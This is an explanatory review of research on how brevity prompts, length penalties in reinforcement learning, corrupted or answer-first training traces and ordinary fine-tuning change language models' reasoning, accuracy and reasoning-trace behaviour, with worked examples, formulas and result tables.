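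Averaged over the three models, answers prompted to be concise beat neutral ones only 25.6% of the time on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. On practical tasks, style prompts had only weak side effects on GPT-5-mini.

The judge was one of the three models that wrote the answers, and it rated how expert an answer seemed. Cho and colleagues didn't use human raters. They also didn't measure accuracy, so a correct short answer could have lost to a longer one with a mistake. The result is good evidence that brevity makes answers look less expert to this judge, but it can't show that the models knew less or reasoned worse.

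The researchers also asked Llama 3 to be both concise and expert. Its win rate on expertise rose from 28% to 71%, but its win rate on conciseness fell from 81% to 48%, so its answers no longer seemed more concise than neutral ones. Either showing expertise requires more words, or the judge rates answers as more expert because they are longer.

### Accuracy under brevity instructions

Phare, a benchmark from the AI-testing company Giskard, comes closer to measuring accuracy. Part of it turns satirical or misleading material into serious questions. One question is which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the election. No country had such a plan, but a model answered Italy and described a secret agreement.

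Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested 17 models on these questions in English, French and Spanish. Each model gave about 440 answers under neutral instructions and about as many under instructions to be brief, some of which asked for only "a few words". Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer had passed on the false information. The brevity instructions made a statistically significant difference for 11 of the 17 models, and lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The 11 included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but not GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B.

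In Giskard's own account of the results, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) attributes the drop to lack of space, arguing that a good rebuttal has to acknowledge the false premise and explain the error. This is only partly convincing, because the judges also accepted an answer that merely denied the event or admitted to not knowing of it, and "There is no such plan" takes five words. A request for a few words may instead suggest to the model that the user wants a name rather than an objection. Adding "you may reject the question" to the prompt that asks for brevity would help distinguish these explanations.

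None of the 17 models was a reasoning model. A reasoning model could notice the false premise in its hidden trace even when its answer had to be short, but it may not do so. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better at debunking explicit false claims, but had no statistically significant advantage when the falsehood was a subtle premise of the question. It gives no separate results for brief answers, so it remains unclear whether a trace protects a model against the effect of a brevity instruction.

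*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of brevity. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from standard benchmarks and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then gave these 115 questions to three small and four large models, with a limit of 50 words for maths and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points from 84.4%.

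The size of this gain is misleading, because Hakim chose the questions because the large models had done badly on them. Some of those failures would have been bad luck with a particular prompt, and almost any rewording would have corrected a few. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since it should also have made the small models' scores fall more than they did. But measuring the effect of brevity would require a control with a reworded prompt and no word limit. Hakim's most striking claim, that brevity put the large models ahead of the small ones in maths and science, rests on at most 13 maths and 11 science questions.

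Brevity also didn't help everywhere. On BoolQ, where the model answers yes or no after reading a passage, the large models remained about 24 points behind the small ones. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, with no working, accuracy declined for both groups. This fits the idea that a moderate limit removes digressions while a severe one removes the working. But fewer tokens needn't mean that the model skipped a step, as with the shorter answers that JSON prompts often produce. On the 115 questions, the large models' unrestricted answers were longer than the small models', averaging 202 tokens to 127, but contained slightly fewer explicit reasoning steps, averaging 9.1 to 10.5.

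### A word limit in a coding assistant

The harm from a length limit can be hard to notice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to its coding assistant's prompt in April 2026. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a program) and to 100 words in its final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

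The limit on final responses may have removed only explanation, but the limit on text between tool calls restricted writing that can also serve as notes for the model's next step. Anthropic doesn't report separate results for the two limits, so it's unclear whether losing those notes contributed to the drop.

Anthropic had made two other changes that affected the hidden reasoning but did not limit the length of the visible answer. In March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but users found the assistant less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions. The assistant kept working but became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. A user who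 saw only the answers would have had trouble telling which of the three changes had made them worse.

### Controlling length during training

Developers can also train a model to be brief. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty for length from each answer's reward, but this can teach the model to prefer short, bad answers. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that avoids this for open-ended tasks such as writing and advice, which have no single correct answer.

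In their training, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them for quality. Each answer's advantage $A_i$ is its score minus the group's average. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it's negative. The size of the advantage determines the strength of the update.

Suppose there are only five answers, with these scores and lengths:

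| Answer | Quality score | Tokens | Advantage from quality | Advantage after length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1,000 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 600 | +0.3 | +0.435 |
| C | 0.4 | 200 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.4 | 900 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| E | 0.0 | 700 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the developers added 0.15 to C's score for being short, C would have 0.55 and the group's average would rise to 0.53. C's advantage would become positive, so training would encourage a poor answer. The higher average would also lower the advantage of every other answer, whatever its length.

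Weng and colleagues calculate the advantages from quality alone and only then add a bonus for brevity:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \lambda h_i.$$

The term $h_i$ is zero unless the answer has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average length of all answers with a positive advantage. It rises in proportion to how far the answer falls below that average, and reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is half the average length or less. In the example, A and B average 800 tokens, and B is 25% shorter than that, so its $h$ is 0.5. The bonus is never negative and goes only to answers that already have a positive advantage, so it can change the size of an advantage but not its sign. Whether an answer becomes more or less likely therefore still depends on its quality.

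The strength of the bonus, $\lambda$, depends on how clearly quality separates the good answers. Let $s_{\text{all}}$ be the gap between the highest score and the 25th percentile, and $s_+$ the gap between the best and worst answers with a positive advantage. With the researchers' main settings,

$$\lambda = s_{\text{all}}\left[0.3 + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}}\right)\right],$$

with the ratio capped at 1. In the example, $s_{\text{all}}$ is 0.5 and $s_+$ is 0.1, so $\lambda$ is 0.27 and B's bonus is 0.135. B overtakes A because it is much shorter and almost as good. If A had been far better than B, $\lambda$ would have been smaller relative to the spread of scores.

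The researchers compared this method with quality-only training and with two earlier methods, GR³ and GRLC, that add length to the reward itself. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks, which cover instruction following, difficult open-ended requests and creative writing.

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | GLM-4.7-Flash tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
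| Before this training | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| Quality, then length bonus | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |

The new method cut length by about a third relative to quality-only training and kept essentially all of the gain in quality, while the earlier methods kept between 68% and 76% of it. Part of their loss seems to come from updates whose sign was reversed. When Weng and colleagues cancelled all such updates in GR³, the share of the gain it kept rose from about 76% to 87%, with almost the same cut in length.

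With a stronger bonus, Qwen's output was 46% shorter than after quality-only training, but the model kept only 74% of the gain. Instruction following also declined, which the averages don't show. Quality-only training had already lowered GLM's score on that benchmark from 53.0 to 40.1, and the length bonus lowered it to 39.0. Gains on the other two benchmarks, which an AI judge scored, more than offset this decline in the averages.

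The token counts in these results combine the reasoning trace with the visible answer. A cut of a third could therefore come from a shorter trace, a shorter answer, or both. GRLC measures the two lengths separately during training, but the published comparison reports only the total.

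## Fine-tuning experiments on form without correct content

Length is one feature of form that training can change separately from quality. Some researchers have separated form from content more drastically by training models on reasoning with wrong numbers, wrong answers or jumbled steps. If a model trained on wrong sums gets better at maths, the improvement must come from something other than the sums.

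### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Many of these experiments bear on a hypothesis from Zhou and colleagues. They proposed in 2023 that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in Vergara-Browne et al.), and that alignment shows it which of its possible formats to use with people. They had turned a pretrained model into a strong assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen examples, known as the LIMA set. So few examples could hardly have taught the model much about the world, but they could show it what an assistant's answer looks like.

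The LIMA results came mainly from open-ended requests. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 examples, 1,000 examples or a full training set, then had GPT-4o sort its wrong answers by type of error. On GSM8K and on questions that require chaining two facts, the format errors settled after about 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling as the training set grew. Across several models and tasks, accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

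$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task.

They also compared training on 1,000 LIMA chat examples with training on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's answer 0.24% of the time. A researcher who looked only at win rates would have concluded that the LIMA examples were enough to teach the model math.

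Another test in the paper used 100 news events from after the model's pretraining. Each question required one reasoning step beyond the event itself, such as naming the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023. When the prompt included the event, the pretrained model answered 34% correctly, a LIMA-trained version 48%, and a version trained on other two-step questions 71%. Learning to answer like an assistant may explain the rise to 48%, but not the further rise to 71%. However, the two-step examples also taught the model to write down the intermediate answer before the final one, and it is unclear under the hypothesis whether that counts as format or capability.

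Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to remove this vagueness by measuring how much a pretrained model still lacks. Suppose a computer already holds the model's weights, $\theta$, and someone sends it a program that uses them to do a task. The program may include a prompt, training examples or extra weights. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

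$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Under this hypothesis, a short program is enough for many difficult tasks once the model is available. The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without a program. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about five million bits to reach its best score, but after post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Some of this change may come from GSM8K training problems in the post-training data.

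This definition can fit the earlier results. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should produce all the possible improvement. Under this definition, which includes a target score, a short program can supply most of the improvement even if the rest takes far more information. However, nobody can compute the shortest program, so every figure is an upper bound, and there is no natural cut-off for "short". The measure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of missing information. A 545-byte prompt might only set the layout, or it might get the model to write out intermediate results, which can change the computation.

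Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) to find out what information each model held. The probes could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, but the models could not do so in their own answers and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made those answers worse on average. For negated statements, the probes recovered whether each statement was true almost perfectly from every model. Several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this.

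In these tests, post-training mostly changed how the models used information they already had. This partly supports the hypothesis, but using information correctly involves more than format. In the two models for which Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage of training, the authorship answers changed during supervised fine-tuning, and the change depended on weights in the early layers. A change in wording alone would more likely depend on layers near the output.

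### Layout and the order of steps

Researchers disagree partly because they use "form" and "structure" to mean different things. In the library's boiler problem, putting the reasoning under a heading or between tags changes the layout. Moving the recommendation to the front changes the logical order. Writing £8,000 instead of £7,000 for the total repair cost makes a step wrong without changing the layout or the logical order.

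*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that replacing the meaningful tags in the training traces with arbitrary words made little difference, but removing the separators altogether sharply lowered performance. A model apparently needs some boundary between the parts of a trace, but not a particular label.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) also concluded that structure matters more than content, but by structure they meant how the steps are ordered and connected. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the traces. When they rearranged the steps, they kept the tags around the reasoning and the solution in place. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four maths benchmarks and on AIME 2024 alone.

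| Training traces | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.2 | 16.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | 10.0 |

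(The published average for the untrained model is 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Training on wrong answers kept about three quarters of the improvement, while shuffling all the steps removed most of it. The shuffled traces contained the same steps, so the model trained on them had missed how each step led to the next. It still copied their style, and over 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The model trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

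Deleting every step left only the final solution with its explanation, and the model did worse than before training. (A model can also lose the habit of writing a trace altogether after ordinary fine-tuning, as *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) documents.)

Content still mattered, since randomising every digit did far more harm than any change to the steps. The tolerance for randomising 70% of digits is also less surprising than it looks. Each randomised digit has a one in ten chance of being correct, so the correct digit would still appear about 37% of the time and any particular wrong one only 7%. A model could learn the right arithmetic from data like that, but not from data in which every digit is random.

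The effect of corrupting the steps also depends on how many are corrupted. Shuffling, deleting or replacing a third of them left average scores between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as training on wrong answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point loss from wrong answers on that test is three problems. The safest conclusion is that a model can learn from partly corrupted reasoning but learns very little when the steps don't follow from one another.

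### What wrong traces teach

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the wrong-answer test on a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones, and fine-tuned separate copies of several models on each set. On maths benchmarks, the models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and improved 94.7% as much over the original models. On science, coding and general reasoning, the average difference between the two groups was about one point.

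The researchers explain this by distinguishing facts from reasoning behaviours, such as breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through to the end. One error can make the final answer wrong even when the rest of the derivation is sound. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 13% to 34.6% on the problems it had trained on, compared with 36.4% for the copy trained on correct traces. If the models had memorised the wrong answers, they should have done badly on those problems.

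Another test used only problems that the model could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. For Qwen3-8B-Base, there were 444 such problems, and fine-tuning on repeated solutions to them improved its benchmark scores about as much as fine-tuning on solutions to 3,000 random problems. The model is unlikely to have improved by learning new facts about the 444 problems.

One weakness is that the correct and incorrect traces didn't come from matched problems. Hard problems produce more wrong answers, so the incorrect set probably contained more difficult material, which could have made up for its errors. Most of the steps in a trace with a wrong answer may also be right.

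Final accuracy can also hide a decline in the quality of a model's reasoning steps. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited a medical model before and after training on another model's reasoning. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, excluding steps the audit marked uncertain. Yu and colleagues measured success by final answers, as did Li, Cao and colleagues, so both groups could have missed a similar decline in their models.

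### Training traces that give the conclusion first

Prompts that demand the answer first have had mixed effects on accuracy. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) instead put conclusions first in the training data. They wanted to let users read a model's reasoning while making it harder for competitors to train on it. They had GPT-4o move each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that led to it and remove self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait".

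In a survey of 31 people, respondents rated the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals in most comparisons. But the rewrites were clearly worse as training data. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 54.17% on AIME 2024 after training on the originals and 46.88% after training on the rewrites. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.80% over four benchmarks with the originals and 49.76% with the rewrites.

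Ding and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately, so the reordering may not account for the whole loss. When Li, Cao and colleagues removed every sentence with a word like "wait", scores fell by 3.3 points on average, which suggests the missing self-talk may have contributed.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of early conclusions. It examines a common way of producing training data, in which developers show a model the correct answer to a problem it can't solve and ask for reasoning that leads to that answer. The resulting traces pass any check of the final answer, but the model may have written them by working backwards from it.

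The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve 935 maths problems twice, once without seeing the answer and once working towards a known answer. They kept only the correct traces and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 95.2% before training. The copy trained on traces written towards a known answer scored 78.9%. The drop in accuracy was zero on the easiest problems and 27.2 points on AIME. Shortening the first kind of trace to match the second had almost no effect, so length didn't cause the drop.

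In 438 of the traces written towards a known answer, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning. Training on these traces alone gave 64.2% accuracy, against 94.0% for the other kind of trace on the same problems. The researchers then cut the line that first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the trace, and trained again, which raised accuracy to 88.8%. The rest of the trace was unchanged, so the early answer caused most of the drop in accuracy.

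A likely reason is that once the answer has been stated, the model can predict the later steps by working towards it, so it learns less about how to find an answer it doesn't know. The trained model carried the habit over to new problems. On those that all versions solved, it stated its answer early 45.2% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the copy trained on the other traces. It also failed to reach any answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for that copy.

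Together with the results of Yu and colleagues, this shows that a model can learn well from wrong traces that work towards their answers and badly from correct traces that start from the answer. The comparison isn't exact, because Yu and colleagues mostly trained models with plenty of room to improve, while Qwen3-8B was already close to perfect on this test.

The order seems to matter only when the task needs a derivation. Lee, Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024), the small model Phi-1.5 did better at labeling when its training examples put the reasoning after the label. All three of its scores rose, one from 63.5% to 72.5%.

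These harmful traces were also where the models worked out their answers. A model that reasons in a trace first could learn to open its visible answer with "Recommendation" without learning to guess. A model trained on recommendation-first answers with no trace would be at greater risk of learning to guess, although none of these experiments tested this.

### Eight wrong sums

All the models so far learned by imitation. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested whether reinforcement learning could repair a model that had imitated bad examples. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained model, and the GSM8K problems. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on the full, uncorrupted training set. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the training favoured those that scored above the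 group's average for correctness.

For the bad examples, the researchers inspected wrong answers from a trial run and identified six common errors: a miscalculation, an invented number, a wrong operator, a number in the wrong place, an extra step and a missing step. They introduced these into correct worked solutions by program, in either the first or the last equation. They also varied whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong, and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples in steps of ten. With one correct set for comparison, this made

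$$6 \times 2 \times 3 \times 10 + 1 = 361$$

training sets.

In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and six students have both. The correct answers are 12 brown-eyed students and a class of 18. A corrupted solution starts from an invented 8 instead of 6, which gives 16 and 24. The numbers are wrong, but each step still follows from the one before.

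Fine-tuning alone gave 43.61% accuracy when the solutions were correct and an average of 13.80% when every example was corrupt. The worst sets paired correct working with a wrong final answer, which taught the model to end on a number that its working didn't support. Wrong traces caused much smaller drops in the studies by Li, Cao and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. Most of their models were larger, and their wrong traces contained natural mistakes rather than a deliberate error in every example.

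After reinforcement learning, the differences almost vanished. Average accuracy was about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst single set ended 1.83 points below the correct one. Accuracy before reinforcement learning was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy after it.

The researchers then reduced the fine-tuning examples to almost nothing. Each was a single addition, set out like a GSM8K solution, with tags around the question and the working and a marker before the final answer. Here are a correct and an incorrect example without the tags:

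| Part | Correct sum | Wrong sum |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is 26 + 760? | What is 655 + 115? |
| Working | The sum of 26 and 760 is 26 + 760 = 786. | The sum of 655 and 115 is 655 + 115 = 26. |
| Answer | 786 | 26 |

Eight wrong sums, followed by reinforcement learning, gave the most surprising result in the study.

| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
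| None | 35.00 |
| Correct worked solutions | 60.71 |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93 |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.30 |

These figures are pass@2, which counts a problem as solved if either of two sampled answers is right, so they are higher than single-attempt accuracy would be.

Training on wrong sums isn't better than training on correct ones. The researchers also tried 16 to 256 examples, and the best score from correct sums was 69.82%. The low result from eight correct sums was an exception. A gap of more than eight points between two such similar sets suggests the outcome can be unstable, and repeated runs would show how much of the gap was luck. Otherwise, nearly all the sets of sums beat all 361 sets of worked solutions, so their advantage probably isn't luck alone.

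Misra and colleagues suggest that training on thousands of worked solutions commits the model to one way of solving problems, so it explores less during reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but the sums differ from the worked solutions both in content and in how many were used. Fine-tuning on eight worked solutions would show whether the content or the number of examples matters.

Some of the rise from 35% to 69% may come from putting the answer where the scoring program could find it. The program accepted only a final answer after the right marker, and the model trained without fine-tuning, which scored 35%, wrote badly formatted answers. With 32 attempts per problem, the same model solved 80.1%, less than ten points behind the best alternatives. It could evidently produce a correct answer in the required form on most problems, but not reliably.

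The form that Misra and colleagues study is almost entirely layout. A one-step sum can teach a model where to put its working and its answer, and which comes first, but not how to order a long argument. Their corrupted solutions also kept the original order, so the recovery doesn't contradict the losses from shuffled steps. Their results suggest that a model can learn tags and headings from a handful of examples and acquire the reasoning elsewhere, while the imitation experiments suggest that the order in which one step supports the next is a large part of the reasoning itself.

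Both findings need testing together, since this one comes from a single small model and one set of grade-school problems. Researchers could fine-tune a model on shuffled traces, or on traces that state the answer early, and then apply the same reinforcement learning. If accuracy recovered, a bad order learned by imitation would be a temporary problem; otherwise, developers would have to get the order right before reinforcement learning.

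## Fine-tuning experiments in which the reasoning disappears

A model that has learned to reason in a trace can stop doing so after further training. Organisations often fine-tune open models on their own questions and answers, which rarely include traces. A reasoning model can fit this data most easily by omitting the trace.

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang fine-tuned four small open reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions to measure the extent of this effect. Each training answer gave an explanation and then the final answer, but had no separate reasoning trace. Every 100 training steps, they tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and a set of coding tasks. They trained each model twice with different random seeds and averaged the results.

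### Measuring whether a trace is there

Twist and colleagues sorted every response by the state of its trace. A valid trace is complete, contains some text and can be separated from the answer. An empty trace has opening and closing markers with nothing between them. A trace is missing if the response has no reasoning block, and truncated if the block opens but never closes. These categories describe only structure, so a valid trace may still contain mistakes.

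The researchers also calculated accuracy among the responses with valid traces. If $v$ is the share of responses with a valid trace, $a_v$ the accuracy among them and $a_0$ the accuracy among the rest, overall accuracy is

$$a = v\,a_v + (1-v)\,a_0.$$

Benchmarks normally report only $a$, which can stay the same or even rise while $v$ falls to zero.

### An empty block or no block

A fine-tuning example without a reasoning trace can either include an empty reasoning block before the answer or start with the answer. Qwen3-8B's chat template inserts the empty block, while the other three models omit it by default. The table gives accuracy and the share of valid traces at the end of training, both in per cent.

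| Model | Training format | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| | No block | 52.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| | Empty block | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | Before training | 34.0 | 73.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| | No block | 53.5 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 99.4 |
| | Empty block | 51.4 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
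| Llama-R1-8B | Before training | 32.4 | 57.4 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| | No block | 54.5 | 0.2 | 69.9 | 58.6 |
| | Empty block | 43.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 100.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before training | 23.8 | 83.6 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| | No block | 19.9 | 59.2 | 41.4 | 44.9 |
| | Empty block | 22.9 | 61.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 |

On chemistry, Qwen and Nemotron stopped writing valid traces altogether, whether or not the training data marked the missing reasoning with an empty block, while their accuracy rose to between 51% and 54%. With the empty block, Qwen had lost nearly all its chemistry traces by step 400 of 2,000. Llama-R1 kept valid traces in 71% of chemistry responses when trained with the empty block and in almost none when trained without it, but the version trained without it was 11 points more accurate.

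Neither format worked well for every model. On GSM8K, Qwen kept its reasoning traces when the reasoning block was left out but lost many of them when the block was empty. Llama-R1 and Olmo did better with the empty block.

Most of Olmo's invalid traces were truncated. On GSM8K, after training without the reasoning block, over half of its responses never closed their reasoning, and very few of these had reached the token limit. Olmo's chat template adds the opening marker automatically, so the model may have written its whole answer inside the block and then stopped. If so, the problem is partly one of scoring, because a correct solution inside an unclosed block gets no credit.

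The loss also occurs outside chemistry. Qwen lost its reasoning traces on GSM8K after Twist and colleagues fine-tuned it on maths with empty reasoning blocks. When they fine-tuned it on code, it lost them mainly on coding tasks. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen also lost its traces on chemistry. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Llama-R1 closed a reasoning block in at most 50 of 676 answers after training on ordinary instruction data.

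In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) got similar results with empty blocks on other tasks. After training on Rust programming or on summaries, OpenThinker 7B wrote no traces on the task it had been trained for. Its average on three unrelated benchmarks fell from 45.4% to 32.9% after the Rust training and from 46.9% to 20.0% after the summary training. Olmo 3 kept its traces in 100% of responses, but this study counted any trace that wasn't empty, including truncated ones. By that measure, Olmo would have scored about 98% on chemistry as well, so the two results may not conflict.

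### What accuracy conceals

Qwen's chemistry accuracy nearly doubled after training, partly because its responses were no longer cut off. Before training, 27% of its chemistry responses had truncated traces and therefore no answer to score, and afterwards none did. A developer who looked only at chemistry accuracy would conclude that training had gone well.

On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 79.5% with the empty block, but Qwen was still right 98.4% of the time when it wrote a valid trace. Those responses contributed $0.602 \times 98.4 = 59.2$ points to its accuracy. The other 20.3 points came from the 39.8% of responses without a valid trace, only about half of which were correct. Twist and colleagues interpret this pattern as the distinguishing sign of trace collapse, in which a model still reasons well but does so less often. The same developer, seeing only the drop in accuracy, might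 conclude that chemistry training had made Qwen worse at arithmetic.

On these easy problems, Qwen seems to have lost accuracy mainly by failing to finish its traces, and hardly any by skipping them. Empty traces made up 21.7% of responses and truncated ones 18.2%. If the truncated responses all scored zero, those with empty traces must have been correct about 94% of the time. The changes over training are consistent with this: truncated traces rose by 16.6 percentage points and accuracy fell by 15.8. The 98.4% accuracy on responses with valid traces may also overstate the model's ability, because those questions may have been easier.

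Llama-R1's accuracy on GSM8K fell 16 points to 70% after training, whether or not the training format included the empty block. With the block, every response had a valid trace, so the model was reasoning as often as before but getting more answers wrong. Without it, four in ten responses had no trace. These two problems look the same if only accuracy is measured, but restoring the traces could help only with the second.

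### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A model with an empty trace may still reason in its answer. The chemistry answers opened with an explanation, so the models could have learned to reason there, which may be why losing the trace did so little harm on that task. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes responses with an empty reasoning block and step-by-step reasoning in the visible text, from models with a thinking mode that users can switch off.

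When a model's reasoning moves from its thinking section into its answer, the answer may not follow the required format. In *GRADE* (2026), a study of automatic evaluation for AI tutors, a fine-tuned model with thinking switched on left its reasoning section empty and wrote out maths solutions where the task required labels. One of its scores fell from 0.72 to 0.22.

Fine-tuning on short answers can also make a model's visible reasoning disappear. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small assistants on new facts, using answers that averaged about 30 tokens. The typical length of the models' solutions to MATH-500 problems fell from 242 words to 42, and accuracy fell by an average of 28 points. One model was asked for a letter in lower case urging a friend to vote, and it replied with a single sentence, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

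Scores on MMLU fell by only 0.4 points. The researchers scored that test from the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything. This suggests the models kept most of their knowledge and lost the habit of writing out their work. But some of the damage was to answer format. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%.

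Shi and colleagues largely prevented these losses by having each model answer 9,600 general requests before training. During training, a penalty kept the model's token probabilities close to the original ones on those saved answers:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \parallel p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v) \log \frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)},$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's distribution over the next token $v$ and $p_\theta$ is that of the model in training. The average loss across five general benchmarks dropped from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before. Applying the same penalty to the short factual answers left an average loss of 20.6 points, so the training has to include examples of the behaviour that developers want to keep.

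### Loss masking, teacher traces and merging

Loss masking is a cheaper remedy. Fine-tuning normally penalises a model for giving low probability to any token in the example, including the marker that closes an empty reasoning block. Masking removes chosen tokens from the penalty:

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is 0 for the tokens of the empty block and 1 elsewhere. The model still reads the empty block as part of the text before the answer, but training no longer pushes it to produce one.

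Twist and colleagues compared masking with distillation, which here meant training on traces from a stronger model. They gave GPT-5 mini each question and its answer and asked it for a short summary of the steps between them.

| Model | Method | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Masked block | 42.8 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
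| | Teacher traces | 50.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | Masked block | 44.3 | 75.4 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| | Teacher traces | 44.7 | 97.9 | 92.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Masked block | 41.8 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 100.0 |
| | Teacher traces | 55.3 | 98.2 | 68.4 | 100.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Masked block | 20.7 | 61.9 | 64.8 | 69.3 |
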